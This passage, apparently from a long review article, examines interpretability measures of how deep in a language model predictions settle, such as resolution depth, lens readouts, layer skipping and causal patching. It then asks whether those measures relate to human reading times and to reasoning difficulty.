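Both words end at a surprisal of 3 after a total change of 7, so neither number distinguishes them. When surprisal only falls, $D$ is also the area between the surprisal curve and its final value, divided by the total drop. The late word's surprisal averages 7.625 over the whole network, which is 4.625 above its final value, and 4.625 divided by 7 is again 0.66.

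Riccio and Maturo considered a simpler measure, the depth at which 90% of the change is complete. Like prediction depth, it clustered near the output. In their ten models, it fell in the last fifth of the network for 60 to 89% of words, while the median resolution depth was between 0.38 and 0.50.

Because $D$ is an average, it doesn't show how the change is distributed across layers. Surprisals of 10, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 3 and of 10, 8.25, 6.5, 4.75, 3 both give $D = 0.5$, although the first word's surprisal changes only at the two ends and the second's changes evenly throughout. A layer that raises surprisal also counts as much as one that lowers it.

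The starting value can also distort resolution depth. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so the logit lens gives the next word a very high surprisal before the first layer. The drop across that layer can then outweigh all later changes. If the late word in the example started at 40 instead of 10, its resolution depth would fall from 0.66 to 0.23, even if nothing after layer 1 changed. Riccio and Maturo therefore repeated their analysis without the starting value.

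### How much each layer adds

Another approach ignores predictions and looks at the vectors themselves. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's update, $u_l = a_l + m_l$, with the residual stream it was added to:

$$\text{relative norm} = \frac{\|u_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_l\|}$$

The relative norm is the length of the update divided by the length of the residual stream. The cosine similarity is positive if the update points in the same direction as the stream, which suggests that the update strengthens what is already there. A negative value suggests erasing, and a value near zero suggests writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative norm dropped sharply around the middle of the network, and the cosine similarity switched from negative to positive at about the same place.

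These measures take little compute but are easy to overinterpret. The stream grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same length is relatively smaller in later layers even if it matters just as much. Cosine similarity can also hide new information. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine similarity is −0.32, which suggests that the layer is erasing information, although most of the update points in a new direction. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that models may store many features in overlapping directions, which would make the interpretation less reliable.

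In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reduced such curves to single numbers for effective depth, the part of the network that does new computation. They used three cut-offs: the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3. The table gives the results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as fractions of its 28 layers.

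| Task | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence completion | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Primary-school maths | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Competition maths | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The model is very unlikely to have done all its new computation for primary-school maths in the first two layers. The half-maximum rule probably picked up an early dip in the curve. Hu and colleagues say that the logit-lens versions are somewhat unstable.

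The cut-offs also give different results in larger models. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) applied similar cut-offs to models working as agents. For a GLM model on research tasks, effective depth was 0.28 by cosine similarity, 0.67 by KL divergence and 0.78 by overlap. For MiniMax-M2, the overlap measure was 1.00 on all three kinds of task, so it could not have detected greater use of depth.

### Skipping layers and replacing vectors

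None of the measures so far shows that the model needs a layer. The direct test is to skip it. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally and save the residual stream, then run it again with layer $s$ contributing nothing. For every later layer $l$, they calculate how much its update changed, where a bar marks values from the second run:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

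They also measure the change in the output probabilities. In a second version, they skip the layer only for tokens up to some position and measure the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to compute few intermediate results that later tokens use.

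From these effects they calculate a depth score for a prompt, the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The depth score can detect a shift towards later layers but not heavier use of all layers. If the four layers of a model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from first to last, the score is 2. Reversing the order raises it to 3. But if a harder problem made every layer matter twice as much, the importances would be 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the score would still be 2.

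Skipping one layer at a time can also understate the combined effect of several layers. If two layers do similar work, either can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing only one makes both look unimportant. When Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B, only removing the first made much difference to the model's average performance.

Residual erasure tests how long the model needs the information at a particular token. Csordás and colleagues replace the vector at one position and layer with an average of vectors from many other texts and measure how much the answer changes. If a model solves a problem in steps, erasing the numbers needed for later steps should still change the answer at later layers. Erasure can show when other positions no longer use information from a token, but not how much computation the model does with that information afterwards.

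Causal patching traces the information more closely. It relies on swapping in saved values, as researchers do to find circuits, but it swaps the entire vector at one position and layer. Curth and colleagues used short stories about family relations that end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In a story where everyone is a sibling, the answer might be "brother", and changing one relation in the middle to "father" would make it "uncle". They run both versions, then run the changed story again with one vector from the original in place. The recovery score is the share of the original preference that this restores:

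$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Suppose that $\Delta$ is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed story and 1 after patching. The recovery score is then 3/6, or 0.5.

Patching at the changed word before the first layer restores the original answer completely. In later layers, the score at that word falls as the information spreads to other positions, and the score at the final position rises as the information reaches it. In layers where both scores are low, much of the information is at other positions. Researchers can then test whether this stretch of layers is longer for stories with more relations.

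The score is meaningful only if the change to the story alters the model's prediction, so Curth and colleagues had to leave out stories where it did not. Patching also takes a lot of compute, because each combination of position and layer requires another forward pass, and they used at most 30 stories per setting. The direction of the swap can also matter. In models they had further trained on the task, restoring "brother" in a story with "uncle" worked much less well than the reverse. These models attended more to "uncle", so information about it had already spread to unpatched positions before the swap.

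### What can look like extra depth

An answer can be readable from a model's internal values even if the model doesn't use it. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a probe (a simple model trained to extract a fact from those values) could recover the number of items in a text almost perfectly from the vectors at those items. The language model still gave wrong counts, but a depth measure based on that probe would have marked the counting as finished. Lenses are safer because they use the model's own output step, but they are still correlational. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the tuned lens reads by removing the directions that most influenced the lens at one layer of Pythia 410M. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens generally reads information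 the model uses, but not that it does so for every prediction.

The last layers can also change a model's predictions without bringing it closer to an answer. In nearly all the models Curth and colleagues studied, the probability of family words rose through the middle layers and then dipped near the end, as the final layers spread probability over more tokens. They suggest that this improves calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. If the correct answer falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.70 in the last few layers, prediction depth stays the same, but resolution depth and KL divergence count the change. Sometimes the final layers even replace the answer. On the longest stories in the main test, Phi-4-reasoning, an open Microsoft model, ranked the correct answer first up to 50% of the time at middle layers but only 10% of the time at the end,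 where the top token was often a blank line. The prompt format may not have suited the model. Prediction depth would record those cases as settling late, even though the correct answer had ranked first much earlier.

Some patterns in how predictions settle can arise without training. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, found that GPT-2 XL tends to fix its top-ranked token first, then its second, then its third. They proposed that the model works through these as separate tasks. But they also found the same order, though less strongly, for the top four tokens in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. One possible reason is that the highest of many random scores tend to be further apart than the ones below them, so small late updates are less likely to reorder them. A study of depth should therefore repeat its measurements on an untrained network. Riccio and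 Maturo did this, and also recalculated resolution depth with the layers in random order.

Averaging depth over all the tokens in an answer can hide a real effect of difficulty. If five tokens in a 200-token answer settle ten layers later when the problem is hard, the average rises by only a quarter of a layer. Curth and colleagues suspect this is one reason Hu and colleagues found no systematic effect of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over tokens and prompts when they skip layers, in case some late layers matter only rarely. But a maximum can rise with length alone, because a longer text is more likely to contain an extreme value. Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by using questions with one-token answers and measuring depth at the position where the model predicts that token.

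## Do words that people read slowly settle later in the model?

Words that people read slowly settle slightly later in the model on average, but only by some measures. When two words are equally surprising, people tend to spend a little longer on the one whose surprisal changes later in the network. But depth improves predictions of reading time only about a fiftieth as much as surprisal does. It doesn't improve them at all in some collections of text, or when depth means the layer after which the top prediction stops changing. Other studies have found that different layers match different kinds of human behaviour, but this doesn't show that slow words need more layers.

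### The direct test

Riccio and Maturo combined eight English collections of reading data, six from eye tracking and two from self-paced reading. The texts include Guardian articles, encyclopedia entries and a complete Agatha Christie novel. After exclusions, 81,957 words remained. They used the tuned lens on ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to calculate each word's resolution depth, the average depth at which its surprisal changes. The main human measure was go-past time in the eye-tracking data and reading time in the self-paced data.

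A word that settles late might take longer to read for some other reason, so the analysis needed many control variables. Riccio and Maturo used a regression, a formula that predicts each word's reading time from a weighted sum of its properties. The basic version included the word's length, its frequency, its position in the sentence and how predictable it was from the previous word alone. They then added its final surprisal, the entropy of the final prediction, the number of tokens in the word, the total amount by which its surprisal changed across layers, and its surprisal at the intermediate layer that best predicted reading times. They also included many of these variables for the preceding one or two words, to allow for spillover. Finally, they added the resolution depth of the word and of the one before it.

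Adding a variable to a regression nearly always improves its fit to the data used to build it. Riccio and Maturo therefore fitted the regression to about nine tenths of the texts and scored it on the rest, repeating this until they had used every text for scoring. The score is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the regression assigned to the observed reading time. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. A millinat is a thousandth of a nat.

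| Variable added | Added to | Gain per word, in millinats |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Basic regression | 12.05 |
| Entropy of the final prediction | All other controls | 0.85 |
| Resolution depth | All controls | 0.26 |
| Prediction depth | All controls | −0.004 |

The gain of 0.26 millinats has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.40 and a p-value of 0.001. It is tiny for a single word but adds up to about 21 nats per model over the whole dataset. The effect on reading time is also small. For GPT-2 models on the Guardian articles, raising resolution depth by one standard deviation lengthened go-past time by 0.6 to 1.3% on the word itself and by 1.1 to 1.6% on the next word. For a reader who normally spent 300 ms on each word, that would be roughly 2 to 5 ms.

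The effect also varies widely between collections. GPT-2's gain comes almost entirely from the Guardian articles, and without them it falls to 0.02 millinats (p = 0.41). Pythia's gain depends similarly on Natural Stories, a set of ten stories that 181 people read at their own pace. Only the OPT models keep a significant gain without either collection. For nearly every model, the gain is near zero on the Christie novel, which supplies 33,624 of the words, and Riccio and Maturo found no obvious reason for this.

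The p-value of 0.001 comes from a test that treats the eight collections as fixed, so it supports an effect in these collections taken together. To estimate the effect in other collections, Riccio and Maturo ran a random-effects analysis, which treats the eight as a sample from a wider population. The average gain in that analysis was 0.07 millinats, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.56 (p = 0.37), so a researcher who repeated the test on a new set of texts could easily find no improvement.

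### Shuffled layers and untrained networks

That average is weak partly because of the scoring method. A regression must estimate a coefficient for each added variable, and errors in those estimates worsen its predictions on new text. Adding two useless variables worsens them by about $1/n$ nats per word, where $n$ is the number of independent words. The smallest collection has 1,305 words, so the expected penalty there is about 0.77 millinats, three times the pooled gain from resolution depth. A small real effect could therefore appear to make predictions worse.

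To separate the effect of resolution depth from the effect of adding coefficients, Riccio and Maturo recalculated it after shuffling each word's surprisals across layers, leaving only the final value in place. A word with surprisals of 10, 10, 9, 5 and 3 might become 10, 5, 10, 9 and 3, which changes its resolution depth from 0.66 to 0.49. The shuffled version adds the same number of coefficients and uses the same surprisals, but it no longer reflects the layers at which the surprisal changed. If the original gain came only from having extra variables, the shuffled version should produce it too.

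Shuffled depth produced no detectable gain (pooled estimate −0.016 millinats, p = 0.79). Real depth did better than shuffled depth in seven of the eight collections, and the random-effects average of the difference was 0.23 millinats (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44, p = 0.016). This comparison is the best evidence that the order of the layers matters and that the effect is not confined to one or two collections.

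The effect might not depend on anything the model has learned, and shuffling doesn't rule this out. A network with random weights also splits words into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, and either step could produce patterns that happen to correlate with reading time. This is a serious possibility because GPT-2 XL with random weights fixes its top-ranked tokens in much the same order as the trained model. Riccio and Maturo therefore ran the whole analysis on four untrained networks. The gain was −0.03 millinats (p = 0.75) for these networks together, compared with 0.22 (p = 0.025) for trained models read out in the same way.

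However, tuned lenses were available only for trained models, so the comparison with untrained networks had to use the logit lens. With that lens, nearly all of the trained models' gain came from the first layer. When Riccio and Maturo left out the surprisal before that layer, the gain fell to 0.01 millinats (p = 0.39). So the untrained networks rule out architecture and tokenisation as explanations for a change in the first layer, but not for the later changes that the tuned lens picks up. Checking those would require tuned lenses for untrained networks.

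The result held up in several other checks, including one restricted to single-token words. It weakened most when the controls included the total change in the previous word's surprisal. The gain then fell to 0.12 millinats (p = 0.029), and the gains for GPT-2 and Pythia individually were no longer significant. Some of the slowdown on the word after a late-settling word therefore reflects how much the late-settling word's surprisal changed, rather than how late it changed.

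### Which words settle late

Words that settle late tend to be shorter and more common than words that settle early, so they are not the ones most people would call difficult. Riccio and Maturo sorted words into ten groups by final surprisal, then compared the 20% of words in each group with the highest resolution depth to the 20% with the lowest. The late-settling words were shorter in 74 of 80 combinations of model and collection, and more frequent in 65. They were also a little more likely to be function words, such as articles and prepositions, with a median share of 55% compared with 50% for the early-settling words.

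Among words of middling surprisal in the Guardian articles, the most common ones that settled late in GPT-2 XL included "and", "in", "a", "the" and "to". The most common ones that settled early were "the", "have", "has", "is" and "was". Since "the" is on both lists, resolution depth must vary between uses of the same word. Adding a control for function words left the gain at 0.26 millinats.

People generally read short, common words quickly, so they don't read the late-settling words especially slowly overall, but they do read them slightly more slowly than length, frequency and surprisal would predict. Riccio and Maturo suggest that these words can be determined from the wider context but not from the nearby words alone. After "The committee approved the plan", for example, the next word could be "and", "in" or "to", and the words just before it don't narrow the choice much. Many of the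 late-settling words begin a new phrase, as these do.

Prediction depth, which tracks the model's top-ranked token, did not help predict reading times. Neither did the depth of the largest single drop in surprisal, nor the depth after which surprisal stays close to its final value. This may be because all three measures reduce a gradual process to one layer, and because prediction depth often tracks a different word from the one the person reads. These data do not support the simplest version of the idea, that the model settles on a prediction at a later layer for words that people read slowly.

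### Which layers match human reading

Another group of studies does not measure when each word settles. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated the surprisal of every word at every layer, then tested which layer's surprisals best predicted a whole set of human data. The models came from the same three families but had up to 66 billion parameters.

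The layer whose surprisal best fit the human data depended on the task. In the Maze task, people see two words and choose the one that continues the sentence, which takes longer than self-paced reading and requires more attention to context. Both kinds of data exist for Natural Stories, so the comparison uses the same text. The table shows how much logit-lens surprisal from each part of the network improved the fit, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood, averaged over models.

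| Part of the network | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of layers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

First-pass gaze durations mostly followed the same pattern as self-paced reading. Later layers tended to better predict the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 ms after a word appears. But in one set of sentences, late layers fitted even the fast measures best, and the pattern did not clearly extend to other measures such as second-pass gaze duration.

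These results partly explain why larger models' surprisals fit reading times worse in earlier comparisons, which used only the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that when they chose the best layer in each model, larger models generally fit reading times as well as smaller ones or better. They also found that surprisals from early layers resemble those of a bigram model, while those from later layers resemble those of a large model using the full context. This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's finding that simple statistics over one or two preceding words predict eye movements well.

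The table doesn't show that slower words settle later. Each column covers a whole dataset, and the Maze task is slower for every word, easy or hard. The study also chose the best layer using the same data it scored, which favours intermediate layers because there are so many to choose from. Riccio and Maturo avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training texts. Resolution depth improved their predictions even when they already included that layer's surprisal.

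Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, address the question more directly by comparing easy and hard sentences. They used self-paced reading times from Huang and colleagues for 24 matched sentence pairs in each of five constructions. One pair contrasts "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" with the same sentence using "who was fed". At early layers, "remained" had almost the same surprisal in both versions. The researchers suggest that early layers respond mainly to nearby words, and "the lamb remained" is normal on its own. Later layers predicted a larger slowdown than early ones, but no layer of any of the 19 models predicted one as large as people showed.

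They then measured whether surprisal from deeper layers fitted reading times better for the words around the difficult point. A positive correlation means that deeper layers fitted better. The results below are for Pythia 12B.

| Harder and easier version | Correlation, harder | Correlation, easier |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained" / "The girl who was fed the lamb remained" | 0.88 | −0.83 |
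| "that the kids followed" / "that followed the kids" | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained" / the same with a comma after "attacked" | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The relative clauses in the second row are the most persuasive evidence, because both versions contain the same words. But in the third row, later layers fitted better whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each construction has only 24 pairs and neighbouring layers produce similar surprisals, so even a slight trend across a network can give a correlation near 1. The contrast was also less clear in smaller models.

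If the pattern holds, people's reading at hard points depends on the kind of context that only later layers take into account. That would be a reason to expect hard words to settle later in the model too, but this study did not directly measure when they settle. Its closest measure is the difference between the predictions of the first and last layers. Words with a larger difference generally took longer to read, and for some constructions this difference improved predictions of reading time over surprisal alone. But the benefit was not specific to ambiguous sentences, and the predicted slowdown from ambiguity stayed below 10 ms. Resolution depth appears to add something beyond such differences, since its gain was 0.24 millinats with them included as controls.

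### Vectors and vocabulary

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from the full vector at each layer, rather than from surprisal, which reduces each layer to one number. They mainly used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers. For English, vectors from early layers predicted first fixation and gaze duration better than surprisal did. Surprisal was better at predicting total reading time on one of the two English collections. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, the best predictor varied.

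Early layers may have done well here because their vectors still carry the identity of the word being read. A word's surprisal comes from the vector at the position before it, but Tsipidi and colleagues used the vector at the word itself, which contains the word's identity and has changed little by the early layers. A regression could therefore use that vector to learn which words people usually read slowly, without any information about how much processing those words require. An untrained network would be a good test because it also receives the word's identity, but the team lacked the resources to run one. Riccio and Maturo cite other work from 2026 in which untrained networks reproduced much of the fit of vector-based predictors.

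When Tsipidi and colleagues calculated surprisal with the logit lens, values from the last few layers usually predicted reading times best, which complicates the earlier claim that early layers have an advantage. They note that mGPT and GPT-2 Small, the English model they also tested, are fairly small, and that this advantage may apply mainly to larger models.

The layer that best predicts reading time can also depend on the reader. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) compared 276 second-language readers of English who had large English vocabularies with 228 who had smaller ones. For each group, they calculated an average layer, weighting each layer by how well its surprisal predicted gaze duration. In 10 of 12 models, this average was deeper for the readers with smaller vocabularies. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that people who have trouble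 recognising words rely on context earlier.

The average difference was 0.024 of the network's depth, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. It fell to about 0.01 without two Gemma models, and it nearly disappeared when the measure was total reading time. Hayakawa and Saggion warn against treating a deeper average as a sign of greater difficulty or mental load, because it shows only where in the network surprisal is most informative about a group of readers.

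### Response times in decisions

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied decisions instead of reading. Many of their questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago is a tempting answer for the capital of Illinois because it is much larger than Springfield, the actual capital. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers at every layer of 18 language models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters.

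One measure, time to decision, is the layer from which the model consistently favours the right answer. It was generally later for questions with a tempting alternative. The clearest example is OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, which favoured the tempting answer in its middle layers on questions about capitals and then switched to the right one. GPT-2 favoured the tempting answer throughout, while the largest model always favoured the right one.

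The scoring rule exaggerates the difference because it assigns the maximum time to decision when a model never prefers the right answer. Questions that models get wrong therefore count as late decisions, even if the model settled on the wrong answer immediately. This may also partly explain why the difference was smaller in larger models, which presumably made fewer mistakes.

The researchers then compared the models with people who typed or chose capital cities, classified animals, or judged whether arguments were valid. They predicted people's accuracy and response times from the models' final probabilities. In many cases, adding a measure of how the models' predictions developed across layers improved the fit. The fit also improved for details such as how often people pressed backspace while typing a capital, and in a test of image recognition with two vision models.

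This is better evidence than the layer-matching studies provide that human timing is related to what happens during a forward pass, because the measures describe individual questions. But there were only 42 capitals and 19 animals. The regressions allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so a few unusual questions, each answered by dozens of people, could make the evidence look stronger than it is. Larger models predicted people's behavior better on syllogisms and on choosing between two capitals, but worse on classifying animals.

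### A better estimate or a real cost

If surprisal theory is right, reading time should depend on how probable a word is to the reader, not on how many steps it took to compute that probability. Riccio and Maturo give two possible explanations for why resolution depth still predicts reading time. Resolution depth may help correct the model's estimate of the reader's probability, or people may take longer to read words whose prediction requires more computation.

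To illustrate the first explanation, suppose two words each have a final surprisal of 3 bits. One reaches 3 bits early, while the other is still at 7 bits halfway through the network because only the wider context makes it likely. For a reader who uses the wider context less fully than the model, the second word might have a surprisal of 5 bits. At about 2 ms per bit, that reader would spend 4 ms longer on it than on the first. Resolution depth would predict the delay even though the reader was responding only to surprisal.

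The way resolution depth is calculated makes it hard to tell whether a slowly read word is evidence of late computation or of a lower probability for the reader. If the surprisal of two words only falls, and starts and ends at the same values for both, the word with the later resolution depth always has the higher average surprisal across the layers. That average is itself a kind of probability estimate, and a higher average means a lower probability. Averaging 7 bits and 3 bits, for example, gives 5 bits, or a probability of 1/32, which is the geometric mean of 1/128 and 1/8.

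Average surprisal recovers much of the effect. It gained 0.14 millinats (p = 0.003) when used in place of resolution depth, although it ignores the order of the intermediate layers. Adding resolution depth to it gained another 0.10 millinats, but this was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Riccio and Maturo also tried a flexible weighted sum of the surprisals at all layers, and resolution depth did not add significantly to that either. These results favour the first explanation, as does the good fit of early-layer surprisal to ordinary reading.

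If people's word probabilities differ from a model's mainly because people forget earlier context, then making a model forget should improve its predictions of reading times. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that it makes them worse. This result counts against forgetting as the main reason for the difference, but people's probabilities may still differ from the model's for another reason.

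The decision experiments offer some evidence of real effort, since people's response times were related to changes across layers even after the researchers accounted for the final probabilities. But those probabilities also came from the model, so the first explanation could apply there too. Another study shows that the amount of change in a model is a poor stand-in for effort. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, followed the vector at one layer of GPT-2 from each word to the next. In Natural Stories, people read words faster when the vector moved further, and slower when it departed from the direction set by the previous three words. The study measured change between words, not between layers, so it bears only indirectly on resolution depth.

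Riccio and Maturo propose varying the computation that a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. The probability has to be the reader's, because matching only the model's would leave the first explanation open. One possible design uses pairs such as these:

| Steps | Text |
|---|---|
| One | The tin is in the cupboard. The key is in the drawer. To get the key, Tom first opened the drawer. |
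| Two | The key is in the tin. The tin is in the drawer. To get the key, Tom first opened the drawer. |

The two texts have the same length and mention the drawer in the same places, but the second requires the reader to combine two facts. One group of people would complete the last sentence, and the researchers would keep only pairs in which nearly everyone wrote "drawer" for both versions. This avoids the main weakness of cloze probability, which is that it can't distinguish between unlikely words. The researchers would also check that the model gave "drawer" the same final surprisal in both versions but a later resolution depth in the second. They would then time another group of people reading the texts.

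If people read "drawer" equally fast in both versions, a better estimate of probability would be enough to explain the existing results. A delay in the two-step version would suggest that the extra computation itself slows reading, especially if the delay grew with the difference in resolution depth across many pairs. The experiment would have to time the whole text, because some readers might work out where the key is before the last sentence.

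## Do harder reasoning problems use more layers?

In most tests, language models use about as many layers on hard reasoning problems as on easy ones. The main exception is an experiment with short family stories, in which some larger models needed more layers to reach an answer when they had to combine more facts. Training on a narrow task can make a model use more layers on the harder problems in that task, but there is little evidence that training for long written reasoning does the same.

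### Tests that found no difference

Csordás and colleagues used two standard test sets. MATH contains competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and MQuAKE contains questions that chain up to four facts, or hops. For example, asking for the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* takes two hops. For each level and hop count, they took 20 questions and calculated the depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score stayed flat as the problems got harder. The result was the same for a smaller Llama and three Qwen 3 models.

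Csordás and colleagues also used residual erasure to check whether the numbers for later steps of an arithmetic problem stay important until later layers, as they would if the model worked through the steps in order. In the Llama models, all the numbers mattered equally until about the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. They concluded that models run everything through "a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget" rather than splitting a problem into parts and solving them in turn. They acknowledge that this leaves open how models solve the harder problems.

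The depth score can't fully support that conclusion because it measures only a layer's effects on later tokens. If a hard problem made the model use more layers at the token where it predicts the answer, the score would not show it. With 20 questions per level, a shift of a layer or two could also easily go unnoticed.

Hu and colleagues compared three tasks: everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), primary-school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24). The table shows effective depth by their cosine measure, which is the layer where updates switch from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening it. The distilled models are Qwen models further trained on long reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

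| Model | Total layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Distilled 32B | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Distilled 14B | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Distilled 7B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Hu and colleagues describe effective depth as largely constant across problem difficulty, but their results vary slightly by benchmark. Of the 12 models they tested, seven had greater effective depth on AIME24 (competition maths) than on HellaSwag (ordinary text), and none had less. However, effective depth rose from GSM8K (easier maths) to AIME24 in only three models and fell in four. The difference between HellaSwag and AIME24 may therefore come from the change to maths rather than from difficulty.

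The measures are also too unstable to show whether a difference of three layers is real. The cosine measure drops to layer 11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K for no obvious reason, and the KL measure puts the smallest distilled model's GSM8K result at layer 1. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two logit-lens measures show a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 60, 57 and 59 layers by KL divergence and 61, 59 and 60 by overlap.

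*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models still solve maths problems after all the weights in one layer are set to zero. Apart from the first layers, which models need to produce coherent text, layer 23 mattered most in Qwen 2.5 7B and layers 15 and 18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy by 60 to 80%, and the same layers mattered most at all five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark. On trivia questions, no layer mattered much more than the others, and the largest drops were 10 to 30%. This again suggests that which layers a model relies on depends more on the kind of task than on its difficulty.

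But this test shows which layers a model can't do without, not how many it uses. Even an easy maths problem probably has some step that needs layer 23, and one failed step can ruin a written solution. So layer 23 could be critical at every difficulty level even if harder problems relied on it more often.

### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues designed their experiment to control both difficulty and measurement more closely. Each story states 2 to 10 family relations, and the model has to combine them all to predict one word. A story with two relations might read "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's", with the answer "daughter". Because the answer is a single token, the model can't spread the work over a written solution. The researchers generated 100 stories for each number of relations and tested models with up to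 14 billion parameters.

In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the probability of family words starting to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. These models also gave many wrong answers. But in Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

The total probability of family words also rose at later layers for long stories than for short ones, and this measure doesn't depend on getting the answer right. Accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because average accuracy climbs slowly across layers when a model solves few long stories.

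Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in each story and used causal patching to trace how information about it moved to other words. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, and on average it also began to reach the final position earlier. Pretrained models therefore used more layers to move information between words mainly because they started sooner. When the researchers repeated the test with a wider mix of family relations, the information still left earlier but no longer arrived earlier.

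Story length could explain part of this. A longer story has more words after the changed one, and each of them can pick up the information, so restoring only the changed word would stop working sooner. The stories contained no irrelevant sentences, so length and the number of relations always increased together. Padding short stories with irrelevant sentences would separate the two.

### More facts without more steps

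A model doesn't necessarily need one step for each additional fact. Suppose that Ben is Anna's son, Carl is Ben's son, Dan is Carl's brother and Ed is Dan's brother. Working from left to right, a model would first find that Carl is Anna's grandson, then that Dan is, then that Ed is. That takes three rounds. It could instead combine the first two relations and the last two at the same time, to find that Carl is Anna's grandson and Ed is Carl's brother. A second round would then give the answer. For $k$ relations,

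$$\text{rounds from left to right} = k - 1, \qquad \text{rounds in pairs} = \lceil \log_2 k \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten relations take nine rounds from left to right but only four in pairs, while two relations take one round either way. Going from the easiest stories to the hardest could therefore require as few as three extra rounds. Nobody should expect a story with five times as many relations to need five times as many layers, even from a model that uses its depth adaptively.

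MQuAKE questions seem to leave less room for such savings, because the model has to recall the facts itself and can't look up an author's mother before identifying the author. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the intermediate names first. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a different prompt and uses the model's continuation to identify the information the vector holds. The table gives the average earliest layer at which names became readable in Llama 3 8B on questions it answered correctly.

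| Hops | First intermediate name, read at the question's subject | Final answer, read at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The final answer became readable in earlier layers on questions with more hops, and on four-hop questions it became readable before the first intermediate name did. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once and that later attention layers select the relevant ones.

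The wording of a question may make this easier. A question about which continent something is in has only seven possible answers, so the right one can be among a model's early predictions before the model has identified the country. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the four-hop result for Llama 3 remained when Liu and colleagues filtered out unreliable ones. If models often answer this way, the number of hops is a poor predictor of how many layers a question needs, and the flat MQuAKE result is less surprising.

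### The measure and the place of measurement

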